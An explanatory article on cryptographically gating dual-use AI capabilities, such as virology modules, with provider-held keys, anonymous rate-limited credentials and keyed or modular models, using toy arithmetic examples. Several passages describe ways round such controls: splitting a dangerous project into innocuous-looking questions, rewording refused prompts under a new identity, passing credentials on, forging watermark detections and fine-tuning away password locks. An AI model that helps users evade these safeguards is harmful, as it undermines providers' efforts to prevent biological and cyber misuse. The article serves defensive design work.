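# Gating dual-use AI capabilities with a provider-held secret while keeping user queries private

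## How a provider can answer a request it cannot read

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful work, such as planning changes to a virus or finding holes in software. Providers that sell access to such models want to influence who uses these capabilities, how much, and for what. They usually do this by running the model on their own machines and reading what customers send. With cryptography, a provider can instead keep a secret key that every use of the capability requires. Customers must then go back to the provider each time, but they don't have to show it their requests. Gating means making a capability depend on a check that the provider can refuse. How much gating a provider can do without reading requests, and how much misuse it can still detect, are open questions.

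A virology laboratory might have an unpublished finding that a group of mutations seems to weaken a vaccine, and want to use a restricted biology model to work out why. OpenAI has one such model, GPT-Rosalind, and in May 2026 it widened access for vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The laboratory would probably pass the vetting, but it would not want to send its mutations to the provider, where a curious employee, a thief or a court order could expose them before the paper is out. The provider would worry about not seeing the mutations, because they are the best evidence it could have of what the laboratory is doing.

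### Three jobs and two kinds of privacy

"Access control" for AI usually refers to three jobs at once. The first is admitting users, such as deciding that a laboratory may use the restricted model and a stranger may not. The second is metering, which means counting uses and stopping each account or credential when it reaches its quota for a set period. The third is judging content, which means deciding whether to serve a particular request.

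A provider can do one of these well and the others badly. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed five cases of worrying biology requests. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026) recounts that the users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. That is a failure of admission, since the company did not know whom it was serving. But *Anthropic report* (Gounder 2026) describes the same users as scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. A check on whether someone is a real researcher might well have let them in, and knowing their true names and countries would not have shown what the requests were for. Metering requires much less information, since the provider needs to know that two uses fall on the same account but nothing about the person or the request.

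A system can hide who is asking, what is being asked, or both. The virology laboratory is content to sign in under its own name but wants to hide its query. Someone asking about an embarrassing illness may care more about hiding their identity, and could use an anonymous credential, a token that proves the provider admitted its holder without showing who the holder is. Kaminow's *Opal*, a design for putting limits on hidden requests, lists two separate guarantees: obliviousness, which means that the server learns nothing about the input, and unlinkability, which means that it cannot tell that two requests came from the same user. The two are not perfectly separate in practice, because content can reveal its author. A set of mutations that only one group has seen would identify that group, so hiding the laboratory's name while showing its query would achieve little.

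### The oblivious pseudorandom function

The basic tool for hiding a request's content from the provider is a small piece of algebra built on a pseudorandom function, which takes a key k and an input x and returns a string of bits. The same k and x always give the same string, but it looks random to anyone without k. If only the provider holds k, nobody else can compute the string without its help.

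Large websites already use this technique to protect passwords. *The Pythia PRF Service* (Everspaugh, Chatterjee et al., 2015) describes Facebook's version. The web server sends a scrambled form of each password to a separate service that holds the key, then processes the reply further and stores the result. A thief who steals the password database must call the service to test each guess, and its operators can notice a flood of calls and slow it down.

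A provider could treat the laboratory in much the same way, for example by shipping the restricted part of its product as several hundred encrypted modules, one for each family of viruses, and locking each module with the string that the function gives for its name. The laboratory downloads all the modules and needs one string from the provider for each one it opens. With an ordinary pseudorandom function, it would have to send the module's name, and a rival could roughly infer from the name what it was working on. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) avoids this disclosure. It is a two-party protocol in which the user gets the function's value on an input while the key holder learns neither the input nor the value.

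The common construction uses arithmetic from Diffie-Hellman key exchange. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), usually called RFC 9497, is the specification most engineers would use. It is an informational publication of the Internet Research Task Force and, in its own words, "is not a standard", though people often call it one.

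The arithmetic takes place in a group, which here means a set of numbers whose products stay in the set. For example, the powers of 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, are 3, 9, 4, 12, 13, 16, 2, 6, 18, 8, 1, and then they repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so exponents wrap around at 11, and because 11 is prime, every exponent except zero has an inverse that undoes it. The user first applies a public function H that turns any text x into a member of the group. Suppose H turns the module's name into 3, the user picks the random number r = 4, and the provider's secret key is k = 7.

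| Step | Who does it | Formula | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the request into a group member | User | H(x) | 3 |
| Blind it and send it | User | H(x)^r | 3^4 = 12 |
| Apply the key and send it back | Provider | H(x)^(rk) | 12^7 = 16 |
| Remove the blinding | User | H(x)^k | 16^3 = 2 |

The exponent in the last row is 3 because 3 cancels 4. Their product is 12, which is one more than 11 and so counts as 1. The user ends with 2, which is 3^7 in this arithmetic. The provider has raised 3 to its secret power without seeing the 3, and the user has not learned the power. In the full protocol of Davidson and colleagues, the user then hashes x together with this result to get the final string. They write the group operation as addition, so their formulas show multiplication where these show powers, but the steps are the same.

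The number 12 carries no information about the request. An H(x) of 9 with r = 2 would also have produced 12, as would an H(x) of 2 with r = 10. For each of the ten possible values of H(x), exactly one r produces 12, and the user chose r at random, so all ten values remain equally likely, even to a provider with unlimited computing power. Davidson and colleagues call this unconditional input secrecy. It also means that if the provider later learns x some other way, it still cannot tell which of its past calls was for x.

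The provider's key has weaker protection. In the toy group, the laboratory can find k by trying ten possibilities until one turns 12 into 16. Real groups have about 2^252 members or more, which makes that search impractical, but the safety of k still depends on certain problems being hard. The security proof originates in *Round-Optimal Password-Protected Secret Sharing* (Jarecki, Kiayias and Krawczyk, 2014) and covers a single key and one evaluation at a time. Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody had analysed the verifiable version with several keys or with many evaluations in one batch.

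They also describe an attack that gradually weakens the key. Someone who makes Q calls to the service can reduce the key's strength by up to ½ log₂ Q bits. A million calls could take a 128-bit system down to about 118 bits, and they think that going much below 100 would require a very expensive and persistent effort. They suggest limiting the rate of calls or changing the key from time to time, so a provider has a reason to meter its users even if it has no interest in what they are doing. The provider can also split the key among several servers, so a thief has to break into more than one.

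### What the provider sees

After serving the laboratory's call, the provider knows when the call took place and, if it required a login, which account made it. It does not know which module the laboratory opened. The blinded message is the same size whether the input was one word or several pages (32 bytes in one of the groups that Davidson and colleagues specify). The message also changes with every request. If the laboratory asks for the same module tomorrow with r = 9, the provider receives 18 instead of today's 12, although the laboratory ends up with 2 both times. The provider therefore cannot tell from its log whether a user keeps returning to one subject, which an investigator would want to know.

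Of the three jobs, the provider can still do admission and metering fairly well. It can demand an account, count calls, charge for them, slow them down, or stop answering. But it cannot judge content at all, so it cannot refuse one module and grant another, or even tell a real module name from gibberish. Kaminow says of OPRFs in general that, on their own, they give the server no way to restrict inputs it cannot see. The provider can exercise some judgement, but only beforehand, when it decides which modules to lock and which accounts may call.

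Opal tries to let the server enforce some limits on requests it cannot read. With each blinded input, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The user keeps a record of past use, signed by the server, and proves that the new record follows correctly from the old one and stays within the limits. A single-use serial number prevents the user from presenting an old record again. In Kaminow's demonstration, the rules allowed five key requests in total, drawn from at most two folders with at most three files from each, and gave one request back per day. The server enforces these rules without learning which file or folder is involved. Limits on counts are easy to write as equations, but a rule against helping someone make a pathogen more dangerous is harder to write that way.

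An OPRF outputs a string of bits that can serve as a key, a token or a label. It does not run an AI model. The laboratory in the example runs the unlocked module on its own computers. Running the provider's model on a prompt the provider cannot read requires much more demanding techniques.

### Stopping the provider from marking a user

So far the user has had to trust that the provider applies the same key to everyone. Suppose it secretly uses k = 8 for the laboratory and k = 7 for all its other customers. The laboratory would get 6 where anyone else would get 2. In the module example, the laboratory would notice because the module would not open. But in many systems the user later hands the value back as a token that proves a right to be served. If those tokens are meant to be anonymous, the different key defeats that purpose, because the provider would know that any value made under key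 8 came from the laboratory.

The verifiable variant closes this gap. The provider publishes a public key in advance, made by raising a fixed public number to the power k. With 2 as that number, the toy public key is 2^7 = 13. Each answer then comes with a short proof that the power that leads from 2 to 13 also leads from the user's 12 to the provider's 16. To build it, the provider picks a random number, say 5, and computes 2^5 = 9 and 12^5 = 18. It hashes these together with the public values to get a challenge number c, say 3, and then works out s = 5 − 3 × 7, which is 6 once exponents wrap round at 11. It sends c and s. The user computes 2^6 × 13^3, which comes to 9, and 12^6 × 16^3, which comes to 18, hashes them in the same way, and checks that the result is 3. Had the provider answered with key 8, the second product would have come out wrong and so, almost certainly, would the hash.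 (Davidson and colleagues add a step that lets one proof cover many answers.)

The proof only ties the answer to a public key, so a provider could give each customer a different key and still pass every check. Users need some assurance that they all hold the same one. In Pythia, Everspaugh and colleagues' password service, the client compares the public key with the one it saw on earlier calls. This catches a later switch, but not a key that was unique to that customer from the start. A public record of the key gives stronger assurance, and *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that already applies a verifiable OPRF to AI.

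VOW detects watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider plants in a model's choice of words using a secret key. An organisation may want to know whether the model wrote one of its confidential documents, without uploading the document to the provider. The organisation blinds each distinct pair of a word and the words before it, and sends the whole batch. The provider applies the watermark key and returns the results with a proof, which the organisation checks against a signed record that the provider published before anyone used the system. This check stops the provider from passing off a wrong result, though it can still refuse to answer. The organisation then does the statistics itself. In the paper's tests, VOW found the watermark in 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens (roughly, word pieces) and wrongly flagged six unmarked texts out of a million. The provider learns how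 many evaluations the text needed, which reveals something about its length.

Luan and colleagues also found that someone without the key can abuse the service by using the detector's exact answers to construct a text that tests positive even though the model never wrote it. This worked on all three detectors of the relevant type that they tried. An honest audit and a forgery use the same kind of call, and the provider sees only blinded numbers in either case.

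### Showing part of the request

A partially oblivious pseudorandom function lets the provider see one part of the input while the other part stays hidden. Davidson and colleagues call the visible part public input, or "info". Both sides hash it to a number m, and the provider uses 1/(k + m) as its exponent in place of k. If the label "laboratory account, November" hashes to 2, then k + m is 9, whose partner is 5. The provider turns 12 into 12^5 = 18, and the user unblinds that to 13. If the label for December hashes to 3, the same request yields 8. A value obtained under one label does not work under the other, so the laboratory cannot make calls in November and use the results in December if the system requires December's values.

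The label can be designed to reveal more or less. A label containing only an account and a month reveals no more than a login does. If it also named the broad class of virus, the provider could set a tight quota for the most dangerous class and a loose one for the rest, and the laboratory would reveal the class but not the particular module. If the label named the module, the request would no longer be private.

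Pythia, which Everspaugh and colleagues presented in 2015, is the clearest precedent for metering of this kind. To check a password, a web server sends Pythia the blinded password and an account tag in the clear. Pythia combines the two using a pairing, a function that takes one member from each of two groups. Raising either input to a power raises the output to the same power, so blinding the password with r also blinds the result with r, which the web server can remove at the end. Everspaugh and colleagues rejected an ordinary OPRF because hiding the whole input would have prevented the service from limiting guesses per account.

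Because the prototype service could see the tag, it could limit each account to 10 queries an hour and 300 a month, and log any attempt to exceed those limits. At that rate an attacker would need 1.4 years on average to guess a random four-digit PIN. The limits hold even if the attacker has taken over the web server. Sending a false tag does not get around them, because a guess at Alice's password under Bob's tag produces a value that matches nothing in Alice's record. The tag can be a random number for each account, since the service only needs to recognise when two calls belong to the same account.

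Pythia was fast on 2015 hardware. Over an already open connection, a query took about 12 milliseconds within one data centre and 96 between California and Wisconsin, of which 82 were network delay. One rented machine handled 1,350 connections a second, compared with 2,200 when serving a static web page. Pythia also lets the operator replace a key and send the web server a short token that updates its stored values, which makes a stolen copy of the old database useless. In a test, the update took under 97 seconds for 100,000 entries. Changing the key would help the laboratory's provider less, because a customer who has already opened a module can keep the opened copy.

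There is a larger difference. Password guessing is harmful because of its volume, so a service that sees nothing except counts is looking at the right thing. A laboratory or an impostor might need one module, once, and a single harmful call to an OPRF looks exactly like a single innocent one. Proposals for dealing with such customers fall into five main positions:

1. The provider should check people once, at the door, and then count their uses through anonymous credentials without knowing whose uses they are.
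2. It should make its secret a working part of the capability, so that a copy of the model in the wrong hands lacks the restricted ability until its holder calls the provider.
3. It should run the whole model on a request that stays encrypted from start to finish, a technique that goes by the name of private inference.
4. It should know its customers and keep what they send, as Anthropic began to do for its most capable models in June 2026 by holding prompts and outputs for 30 days under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a rule it has since loosened for some business customers.
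5. It should let software read the request while its staff cannot, as in the system that OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which would send the company only a narrow safety signal in place of the text.

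## The case for anonymous, metered access

A provider can charge for requests, cap them and refuse the dangerous ones without knowing who sent any of them. Unlike an OPRF, which hides the input, the schemes for doing this usually let the provider read the whole prompt but hide who sent it and whether the same person sent the previous one. They would not help the virology laboratory much, because the mutations in its prompts would identify it. They would help a drug company that asks about one enzyme forty times in a month, because each question reveals little unless the provider can link it to the others and see what the company is working on.

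In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin illustrate their goal for language models with a user who deposits $100 once and makes 500 queries. The provider receives 500 valid, paid requests but cannot link them to the depositor or to each other. A commenter on the proposal gives the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant in one conversation and about overthrowing the Iranian government in another. If the provider cannot link the two conversations, it cannot leak the link or hand it to a court.

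Supporters also point out that a filter that reads prompts works just as well when no name is attached, so a provider worried about misuse can still refuse a request for help with a pathogen. A name is also often weak evidence, as Anthropic's five biology cases suggest.

Fairness is another argument for anonymous credentials. Websites now tell users apart by internet address, browser details and similar clues. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, reports in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that this already works badly for people on phones or VPNs. It expects AI agents to make the problem worse because many agents will share a few addresses and run identical software, so blocking one attacker may block every customer of the same AI platform. An anonymous credential would let a site limit each user separately.

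Others argue for anonymous access to chatbots specifically. Pham (2024) argued that anonymity would make people more willing to trust and use chatbots that require an account. Two doctoral students who run the Open Anonymity Project made their case in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.

### Privacy Pass tokens

The simplest scheme in wide use is Privacy Pass, in which a user uses up one token per request. The user's software picks a random 32-byte number, called a nullifier, and blinds it. The issuer signs the blinded number, and the user removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. To make a request, the user shows the number and the signature. The service checks the signature, checks that the number is not on its list of used numbers, and adds it to the list.

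A verifiable OPRF can replace the signature. In the toy example from the previous section, the token would be the user's pair of numbers, 3 and 2. When somebody presents the pair, the provider can use its key, 7, to check that 3^7 is 2. It cannot tell whose token this is, because it saw only 12 and 16 when it issued the token.

The provider meters access when it issues tokens. An AI company could, for example, let each account log in and collect 100 tokens an hour. It would know who collected tokens but not who spent them. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of separation for language models, using partially blind signatures, in which the signer can read an agreed part of the message and signs the rest without seeing it.

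Cloudflare lists three drawbacks. In the common version, which uses RSA signatures, issuing each token takes 256 bytes in each direction, or about 500 kilobytes for a thousand tokens. A user cannot safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare records. And nobody can cancel a token once it has been issued. A service that spots an attack can block the offending request, but the attacker's remaining tokens stay valid for as long as the issuer's key does.

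### ARC: one credential, many uses

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a user collect one credential and use it up to a fixed number of times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies the scheme in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The user's software picks a random secret m, and the provider certifies it without seeing it. For each use, the software also picks a number n that it has not used before, from 0 up to one below the limit. It then computes a tag:

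tag = T^(1/(m + n))

Here T is a group element that both sides compute by hashing a public label, such as "November". The exponent has the same form as in the partially oblivious function, but now the user holds the secret.

In the toy group, suppose m is 4, T is 3 and the limit is three uses. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 give the tags 4, 18 and 9, which look unrelated to someone without m. For a fourth use, the software would have to repeat a number, which would produce a tag already on the provider's list. The provider would refuse the fourth use and learn that it came from the same credential as the earlier use with that tag, but not whose credential it was.

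The provider still has to make sure that the user isn't inventing tags. In Yun and Wood's January 2026 version, the user sends n openly, so the provider can check directly that it is within the limit. If n is 1 and the tag is 18, the provider computes T divided by 18^1, which is 4 in this arithmetic. The user then proves in zero knowledge that 18 raised to the certified secret also gives 4, as it does, because 18^4 = 4. A made-up tag would fail this test. (The provider's check in the draft's pseudocode accepts a number equal to the limit, one higher than honest software ever picks, so a modified client could get one extra use.)

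Sending n openly reveals a little information. If two requests in November have n = 1 but different tags, they must come from different credentials. A user can hide n with a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two bounds, but this makes each request larger and slower to check.

Changing the label resets the count. If "December" hashes to 2, the number 0 gives the tag 8 instead of the 4 it gave in November. The two sides agree on the limit when the credential is used, not when it is issued, so a provider could accept the same credential for a restricted biology tool, under one label with a limit of 20, and for everything else, under another label with a limit of 2,000.

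### ACT: a hidden balance

Counting requests is a crude way to meter language models, because one request may take a thousand times as much compute as another. Another draft, *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT; Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), describes tokens that hold a balance from which the user can spend any amount.

In their example, Alice buys 1,000 credits. Her software picks a random nullifier and blinds it, and the service signs it together with the amount. To make a call that costs 50 credits, she shows the nullifier and the price, and proves that her token holds at least 50 credits without revealing the balance. The service checks that the nullifier is new, records it, and signs a replacement token worth 950 credits. The service cannot see the new token's nullifier, so it will not recognise Alice when she returns.

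To prove she has enough credit, her software writes the remaining balance, 950, as ten binary digits and puts each in a commitment, which hides the digit and prevents her from changing it later. She proves that each commitment holds a 0 or a 1 and that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to her old balance minus 50. Ten binary digits can express anything from 0 to 1,023. If she had only 30 credits, the remainder would be −20, which in this arithmetic wraps round to a number with about 252 binary digits, too many to fit into ten. The commitments also combine into a single commitment to 950, which the service signs as her change.

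The service can return part of a payment. If Alice pays 50 credits before the model answers and the answer costs 30, the service adds 20 to her change, leaving her with 970.

Alice must wait for her change before she can spend again, so an AI agent that sends a dozen requests at once would need a dozen tokens. ARC has no such restriction. The service must also give all its customers the same context label, because a label unique to Alice would link all her purchases.

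Alice can also spend zero credits and get back a token with the same balance and a new nullifier. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this as a safe way to transfer credits to another person, but it is awkward for a provider of dual-use tools. A vetted biologist could pass access to someone the provider would have turned away, and the provider could not trace the transfer. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) mentions a possible deterrent, designing credentials so that anyone who shares one must also share a valuable secret, but calls this rather hard to implement.

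### ZK API Usage Credits: a deposit at risk

With ARC or ACT, the provider refuses a user who tries to exceed the limit. Under ARC, the attempt also lets the provider link two of the user's requests. Neither scheme fines the user, whereas Crapis and Buterin want cheating to be expensive.

The user picks a secret k and places a deposit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract adds a hash of k to a public list. Each request uses the next in a series of numbered tickets, starting from 0, and carries a proof that the sender is on the list and can afford the request. The provider sets a maximum price per request, and the user must show that:

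(ticket number + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far

After answering, the provider signs a refund for the difference between the maximum and the actual price. With a deposit of 100 dollars, a maximum price of 1 dollar and an actual price of 20 cents, each answer returns 80 cents. The user can make 496 requests before the formula blocks the next one, because the remaining 80 cents is less than the maximum price of another request. Without refunds, the user would have to stop after 100 requests.

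To penalise anyone who uses a ticket twice, the scheme uses a rate-limiting nullifier, which is based on a straight line. The line's intercept is the user's secret k, and its slope a is a hash of k and the ticket number. The user hashes the prompt to a number x and sends x along with y = k + a·x. This gives away one point on the line, which is not enough to work out k. If the user spends the same ticket on a different prompt, the two points together reveal k.

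Suppose we work with whole numbers modulo 11, so that 11 counts as 0, and the secret is 5 and the slope is 3. If the first prompt hashes to 2, then y is 5 + 6 = 11, which is 0, and the provider sees the point (2, 0). Every other possible secret also has exactly one slope that gives this point. For a secret of 7, for example, the slope is 2. If the user then spends the same ticket on a prompt that hashes to 4, y is 5 + 12 = 17, which is 6, and the provider also sees (4, 6). Between the two points y rises by 6 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 3. The provider can then calculate the secret, which is the value of y at x = 0, as 0 − 3 × 2 = −6, or 5 modulo 11.

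It can tell which points belong together because each request also carries a hash of its slope, and requests that use the same ticket carry the same hash. (With eleven possible slopes, anyone could hash them all and find the right one, so a real system uses numbers so large that there are too many slopes to try.) An honest user uses a new ticket, and so a new slope, for every prompt.

Whoever finds the secret can claim the deposit. Reusing one ticket can also expose a user's whole history, a harsher consequence that Crapis and Buterin do not dwell on. Since k and the ticket numbers determine every slope, the provider can recompute the hashes for all the user's earlier tickets and find those requests in its log.

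The proposal includes a separate penalty for harmful prompts. The user makes a second deposit, and if the provider reads a prompt that breaks its rules, such as a request for instructions for building a weapon, it can have that deposit destroyed. The provider cannot keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The public can also see how often it uses this power. For dual-use capabilities, this is the most interesting part of the proposal but also the least finished. The provider identifies the offending request by its nullifier, which is not supposed to be linkable to any particular deposit, and the post does not explain how the contract would identify the deposit to destroy.

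Other parts needed fixing soon after publication. In a revised version, the provider kept an encrypted running total of each user's refunds. A commenter who had worked as a machine-learning engineer showed in a simulation that the provider could use these totals to link all of a user's requests. Crapis then changed the design so that users disguise the total again each time. The same commenter noted that a provider could understate refunds and that users could not dispute them without giving up their anonymity. He suggested flat prices for a few fixed sizes of request and answer, which he thought would add roughly 20 to 40% to the cost because users would pay for answer length they did not use. Another commenter doubted that the system had any market, because people who really want privacy will run models on their own machines and because a long series of prompts tends to identify its author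 anyway.

### STAR: an enclave as gatekeeper

*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the cryptographic proofs with an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the service hosts but is not supposed to be able to inspect. When a user registers, the service checks the user's identity, and the enclave creates a random user number, encrypts it and sends it to the user. For each request, the user encrypts that number, a counter and the current time window so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave checks that the counter is below the limit K, hashes the three values together, and passes the hash to the service. The service refuses any hash it has already received in the current window.

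The enclave does not keep a count for each user because the service could use the counters to recognise returning users. Each counter would have its own place in memory, and the service can observe which parts of memory the enclave accesses, even without reading the contents. With hashes, the service can keep the records itself.

Akama and colleagues prove that someone with N registrations can make at most K × N successful requests per window, where K is the limit per registration. With their default limit of 100 a minute, a person with ten registrations can make 1,000 requests a minute. The proof doesn't limit how many times a person can register, and they leave fake accounts to whoever checks identities. They also exclude attacks on the hardware, so STAR's users have to trust the chip's maker, whereas ARC's users have to trust only the mathematics.

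In return, STAR is faster than ARC. One processor core handled about 13,900 requests a second, compared with 493 for ARC, and each request carried 192 extra bytes, compared with 1,248.

| Scheme | What the user holds | What happens on overuse | Server time per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass (RSA version) | One token for each use | Refusal | 0.04 ms, after 2.69 ms to issue the token |
| ARC | One credential for a fixed number of uses | Refusal, and the two uses with the same tag become linkable | 0.74 ms (Cloudflare) or 2.03 ms (Akama and colleagues) |
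| ACT | A token with a hidden balance | Refusal | 1.79 ms |
| ZK API Usage Credits | A secret and a deposit | Loss of the deposit and exposure of earlier requests | No measurement given |
| STAR | A credential that the enclave can read | Refusal | 0.07 ms |

The two figures for ARC come from different machines and probably from different versions. Akama and colleagues give a message size that grows with the logarithm of the limit, as it would if a range proof hid the number n, while Cloudflare measured a version without a range proof. The differences matter to a website trying to withstand a flood of traffic, which is the use STAR is designed for. A large language model often takes seconds to answer, so two milliseconds would hardly matter to an AI provider.

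STAR has one privacy advantage over Privacy Pass that matters here, which is that users register only once. Privacy Pass users have to come back for more tokens, often under their own names. A company that both issues and accepts tokens, as an AI provider normally would, can guess that a request arriving moments after it issues tokens came from the person who received them.

### No deny lists and no audits

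Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, favour anonymous access and acknowledge what it rules out. In their draft, an outside organisation vets the operators of automated web agents. An agent proves to a website in zero knowledge that it holds an approval from that organisation, without revealing which approval, and receives an ARC credential in exchange. The website can then limit each agent's requests and set conditions, for example that the operator be a non-profit or have paid. It cannot keep a list of particular agents to admit or block, and it cannot audit what any one agent has done. Rescorla and Barnes left these functions out because they do not want to make it easy for websites to discriminate against individual agents.

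Anonymity is a serious problem for dual-use AI, even though the provider can read every prompt. Someone whose request is refused can reword it and return as a stranger. Someone else can split a dangerous project into twenty questions that each look like coursework and are mixed in with everyone else's in the provider's log. The provider might be able to regroup them by subject and writing style, but it could then also link a drug company's forty questions about its enzyme, which would take away the anonymity its customers were promised.

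Rescorla and Barnes note that a user is hidden only among the others whom the same organisation has approved, and that finer-grained controls reduce privacy. A credential issued to every paying customer may hide someone among millions, while one issued only to users cleared for a restricted virology model may hide a laboratory among a few dozen, most of which work on different viruses.

### Credentials that expire or run dry

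An ordinary website can cancel a certificate by putting its serial number on a list. An anonymous credential cannot show a serial number, because that would link all its uses. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes a simple alternative in which credentials expire quickly and the provider issues new ones often. If a laboratory loses its licence, the provider stops renewing its credential, and access ends within the day or the week.

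Refusing to renew an account's access works when the reason for the ban comes from outside the service, but not when the reason is a prompt, because the provider doesn't know which account sent it. Frequent renewal also gives the provider more chances to match login times with request times.

Cloudflare suggests deciding during each request whether the user may continue. Each use of an ARC credential would also require a single-use token, and the provider would issue the next token only if it was satisfied with the request. A user who sent something alarming would get no new token and could not continue, and the provider would never learn who it had shut out. But users could make only one request at a time, and if several websites accepted the same credential, a ban by one would lock the user out of all of them.

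The provider also has to judge each request on its own, and Cloudflare's engineers concede that attacks may be visible only across many requests. Their partial remedy is to use ACT and charge more for suspicious requests. An ordinary question might cost one credit and a question about making a virus spread more easily might cost 200, so a user with 1,000 credits could ask only five of the latter. The hidden balance then serves as a record of suspicion that the provider can add to but not read. However, a vaccine researcher would run out of credits as quickly as a would-be attacker. The provider must also set the price before it returns the change, so a human who reviews the prompt the next morning can't raise it. And if users can buy more credits under their own accounts, running out stops them only until their next purchase.

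### Blocking without identifying

Cryptographers have worked for years on how to block an anonymous user whose misuse is discovered only after the session. In an anonymous blocklist, the provider lists the sessions it objects to, and each returning user must prove in zero knowledge that none of them was theirs. A user who ran a listed session cannot produce this proof, while other users can do so without revealing anything else about themselves.

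Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) report in *SNARKBlock* that existing approaches made the server do work proportional to the length of the blocklist every time it checked a user, and they set out to reduce that work. *Scored Anonymous Credentials* describes another common approach, in which the provider must judge every session promptly and in order, and one unjudged session can hold up all users. Its own design lets the provider judge sessions in any order and change a score before it becomes final. A backlog delays only the users whose sessions are in it.

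*zk-promises*, by Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, goes further by letting a moderator ban anonymous users, or lower their reputation, long after they act. The user keeps a private record and, with each action, gives the moderator a way to change that record later. The user's software must apply any change before the user can act again. For an AI provider, this would fix much of what is wrong with Cloudflare's scheme, because a reviewer could take a week to assess a prompt and still have its sender banned.

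The technology is immature, however. The code for the 2025 paper, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), comes with a warning that it is full of security vulnerabilities and is only for testing performance. The design also does not solve the audit problem. A reviewer who finds one alarming prompt can ban its author but cannot look up the author's other requests or find out whether anyone should be reported to the police. Reputation scores can add up mild suspicions from many requests, but only if each request looks at least mildly suspicious by itself, and a careful person who splits a project into twenty pieces will try to make sure that none does.

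### Secrets that expose only cheaters

The remaining reply is to keep honest users anonymous and reveal the names of those who break the rules. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes three things such a promise can mean: confinement, where mathematics makes a forbidden use infeasible; mediation, where a trusted checker refuses it; and accountability, where the use is possible but can be traced to the person responsible.

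Their example is a payment token that combines all three. It permits one payment of up to 50 dollars to one merchant within a week. The holder can lower the cap to 20 dollars and pass the token to an assistant, and the assistant cannot raise the cap. The merchant checks the amount, the merchant's name and the date. If anyone spends the token twice, the bank can combine the two payments to identify the account that withdrew it, much as two points on a line reveal the secret in Crapis and Buterin's scheme. Mittal and Thakkar also prove that even a corrupt bank cannot frame an honest account holder who neither shared the token nor spent it twice. An AI provider could issue similar tokens, each valid for one call to a biology model during November.

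In the main version of the token, the bank sees enough at withdrawal to recognise the token when somebody spends it, so the token is not anonymous. Mittal and Thakkar offer an anonymous variant, but its holders can no longer pass on a narrower token. The variant also relies on a less standard assumption, and the bank has to issue tokens one at a time because issuing several at once is open to a known attack.

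Such a token can also enforce only quite narrow rules. Mittal and Thakkar stress that a mechanism can check what operation is performed but not why, since the same 50 dollars to the same merchant may settle an invoice or pay a bribe. A token can limit its holder to one call to a biology model in November, but it cannot limit that call to vaccine research. Tracing applies only to overuse, and only after it has happened, so someone who stays within the quota and asks one catastrophic question remains as anonymous as everyone else.

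## The case for making the provider's secret part of the capability

Anonymous credentials control access only while the provider runs the model. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own machines without a quota. A thief might copy the weights, the provider might publish them, or a customer such as the virology laboratory might insist on running the model in its own building. Supporters of keyed models want the dangerous capability to work only if the provider supplies a secret, even in these cases.

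This would suit the laboratory, because its mutations would never leave the building. It would also let a provider publish most of a model and hold back one part. *OML* (2024) takes its name from three goals for a model: it should be open-access, so users can keep and run their own copies; monetizable, so each use needs the owner's permission; and loyal, so the owner's rules take effect before the model answers. Cheng (2025), in slides on the same proposal, also titled *OML*, gives a safety reason for checking beforehand, because an owner can collect an unpaid bill later but no payment can make up for a catastrophic answer.

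### Putting the dangerous ability in one place

A provider can lock an ability on its own only if that ability can be separated from the rest of the model, and ordinary training spreads what a model learns about viruses across all its weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train models to concentrate this knowledge in separate modules. They add a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, they switch on the virology module, which always learns from the text, while the rest of the model learns from only about half of these batches. When the text is general, the main model learns, and they occasionally switch on a random module too, so that the main model learns to work with or without it. Switching off the virology module after training removes most of the model's knowledge of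 virology.

Roland and colleagues tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with 49.2-million-parameter modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model that had not been trained on the texts, and it performed close to normal on everything else. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects grew with model size.

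They also tried to teach the missing subject back, using about half a million tokens of text. The model was about as hard to teach as one that had never seen the subject. But they expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover part of the ability, even from a model trained without the material. Any scheme of this kind can protect only what an attacker can't easily teach the unlocked part of the model, and a great deal of virology is in public journals.

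In this method, the provider switches modules on and off on its own servers, so there is no key. A provider that wanted customers to run the model themselves would have to add one.

### Tiered Language Models

Earlier researchers trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), this lock is weak because someone with the weights can train the model a little further (fine-tune it) on a few examples of the hidden behaviour, and it will then show that behaviour without the password. The paper's own design, Tiered Language Models, puts the key in the arrangement of the weights.

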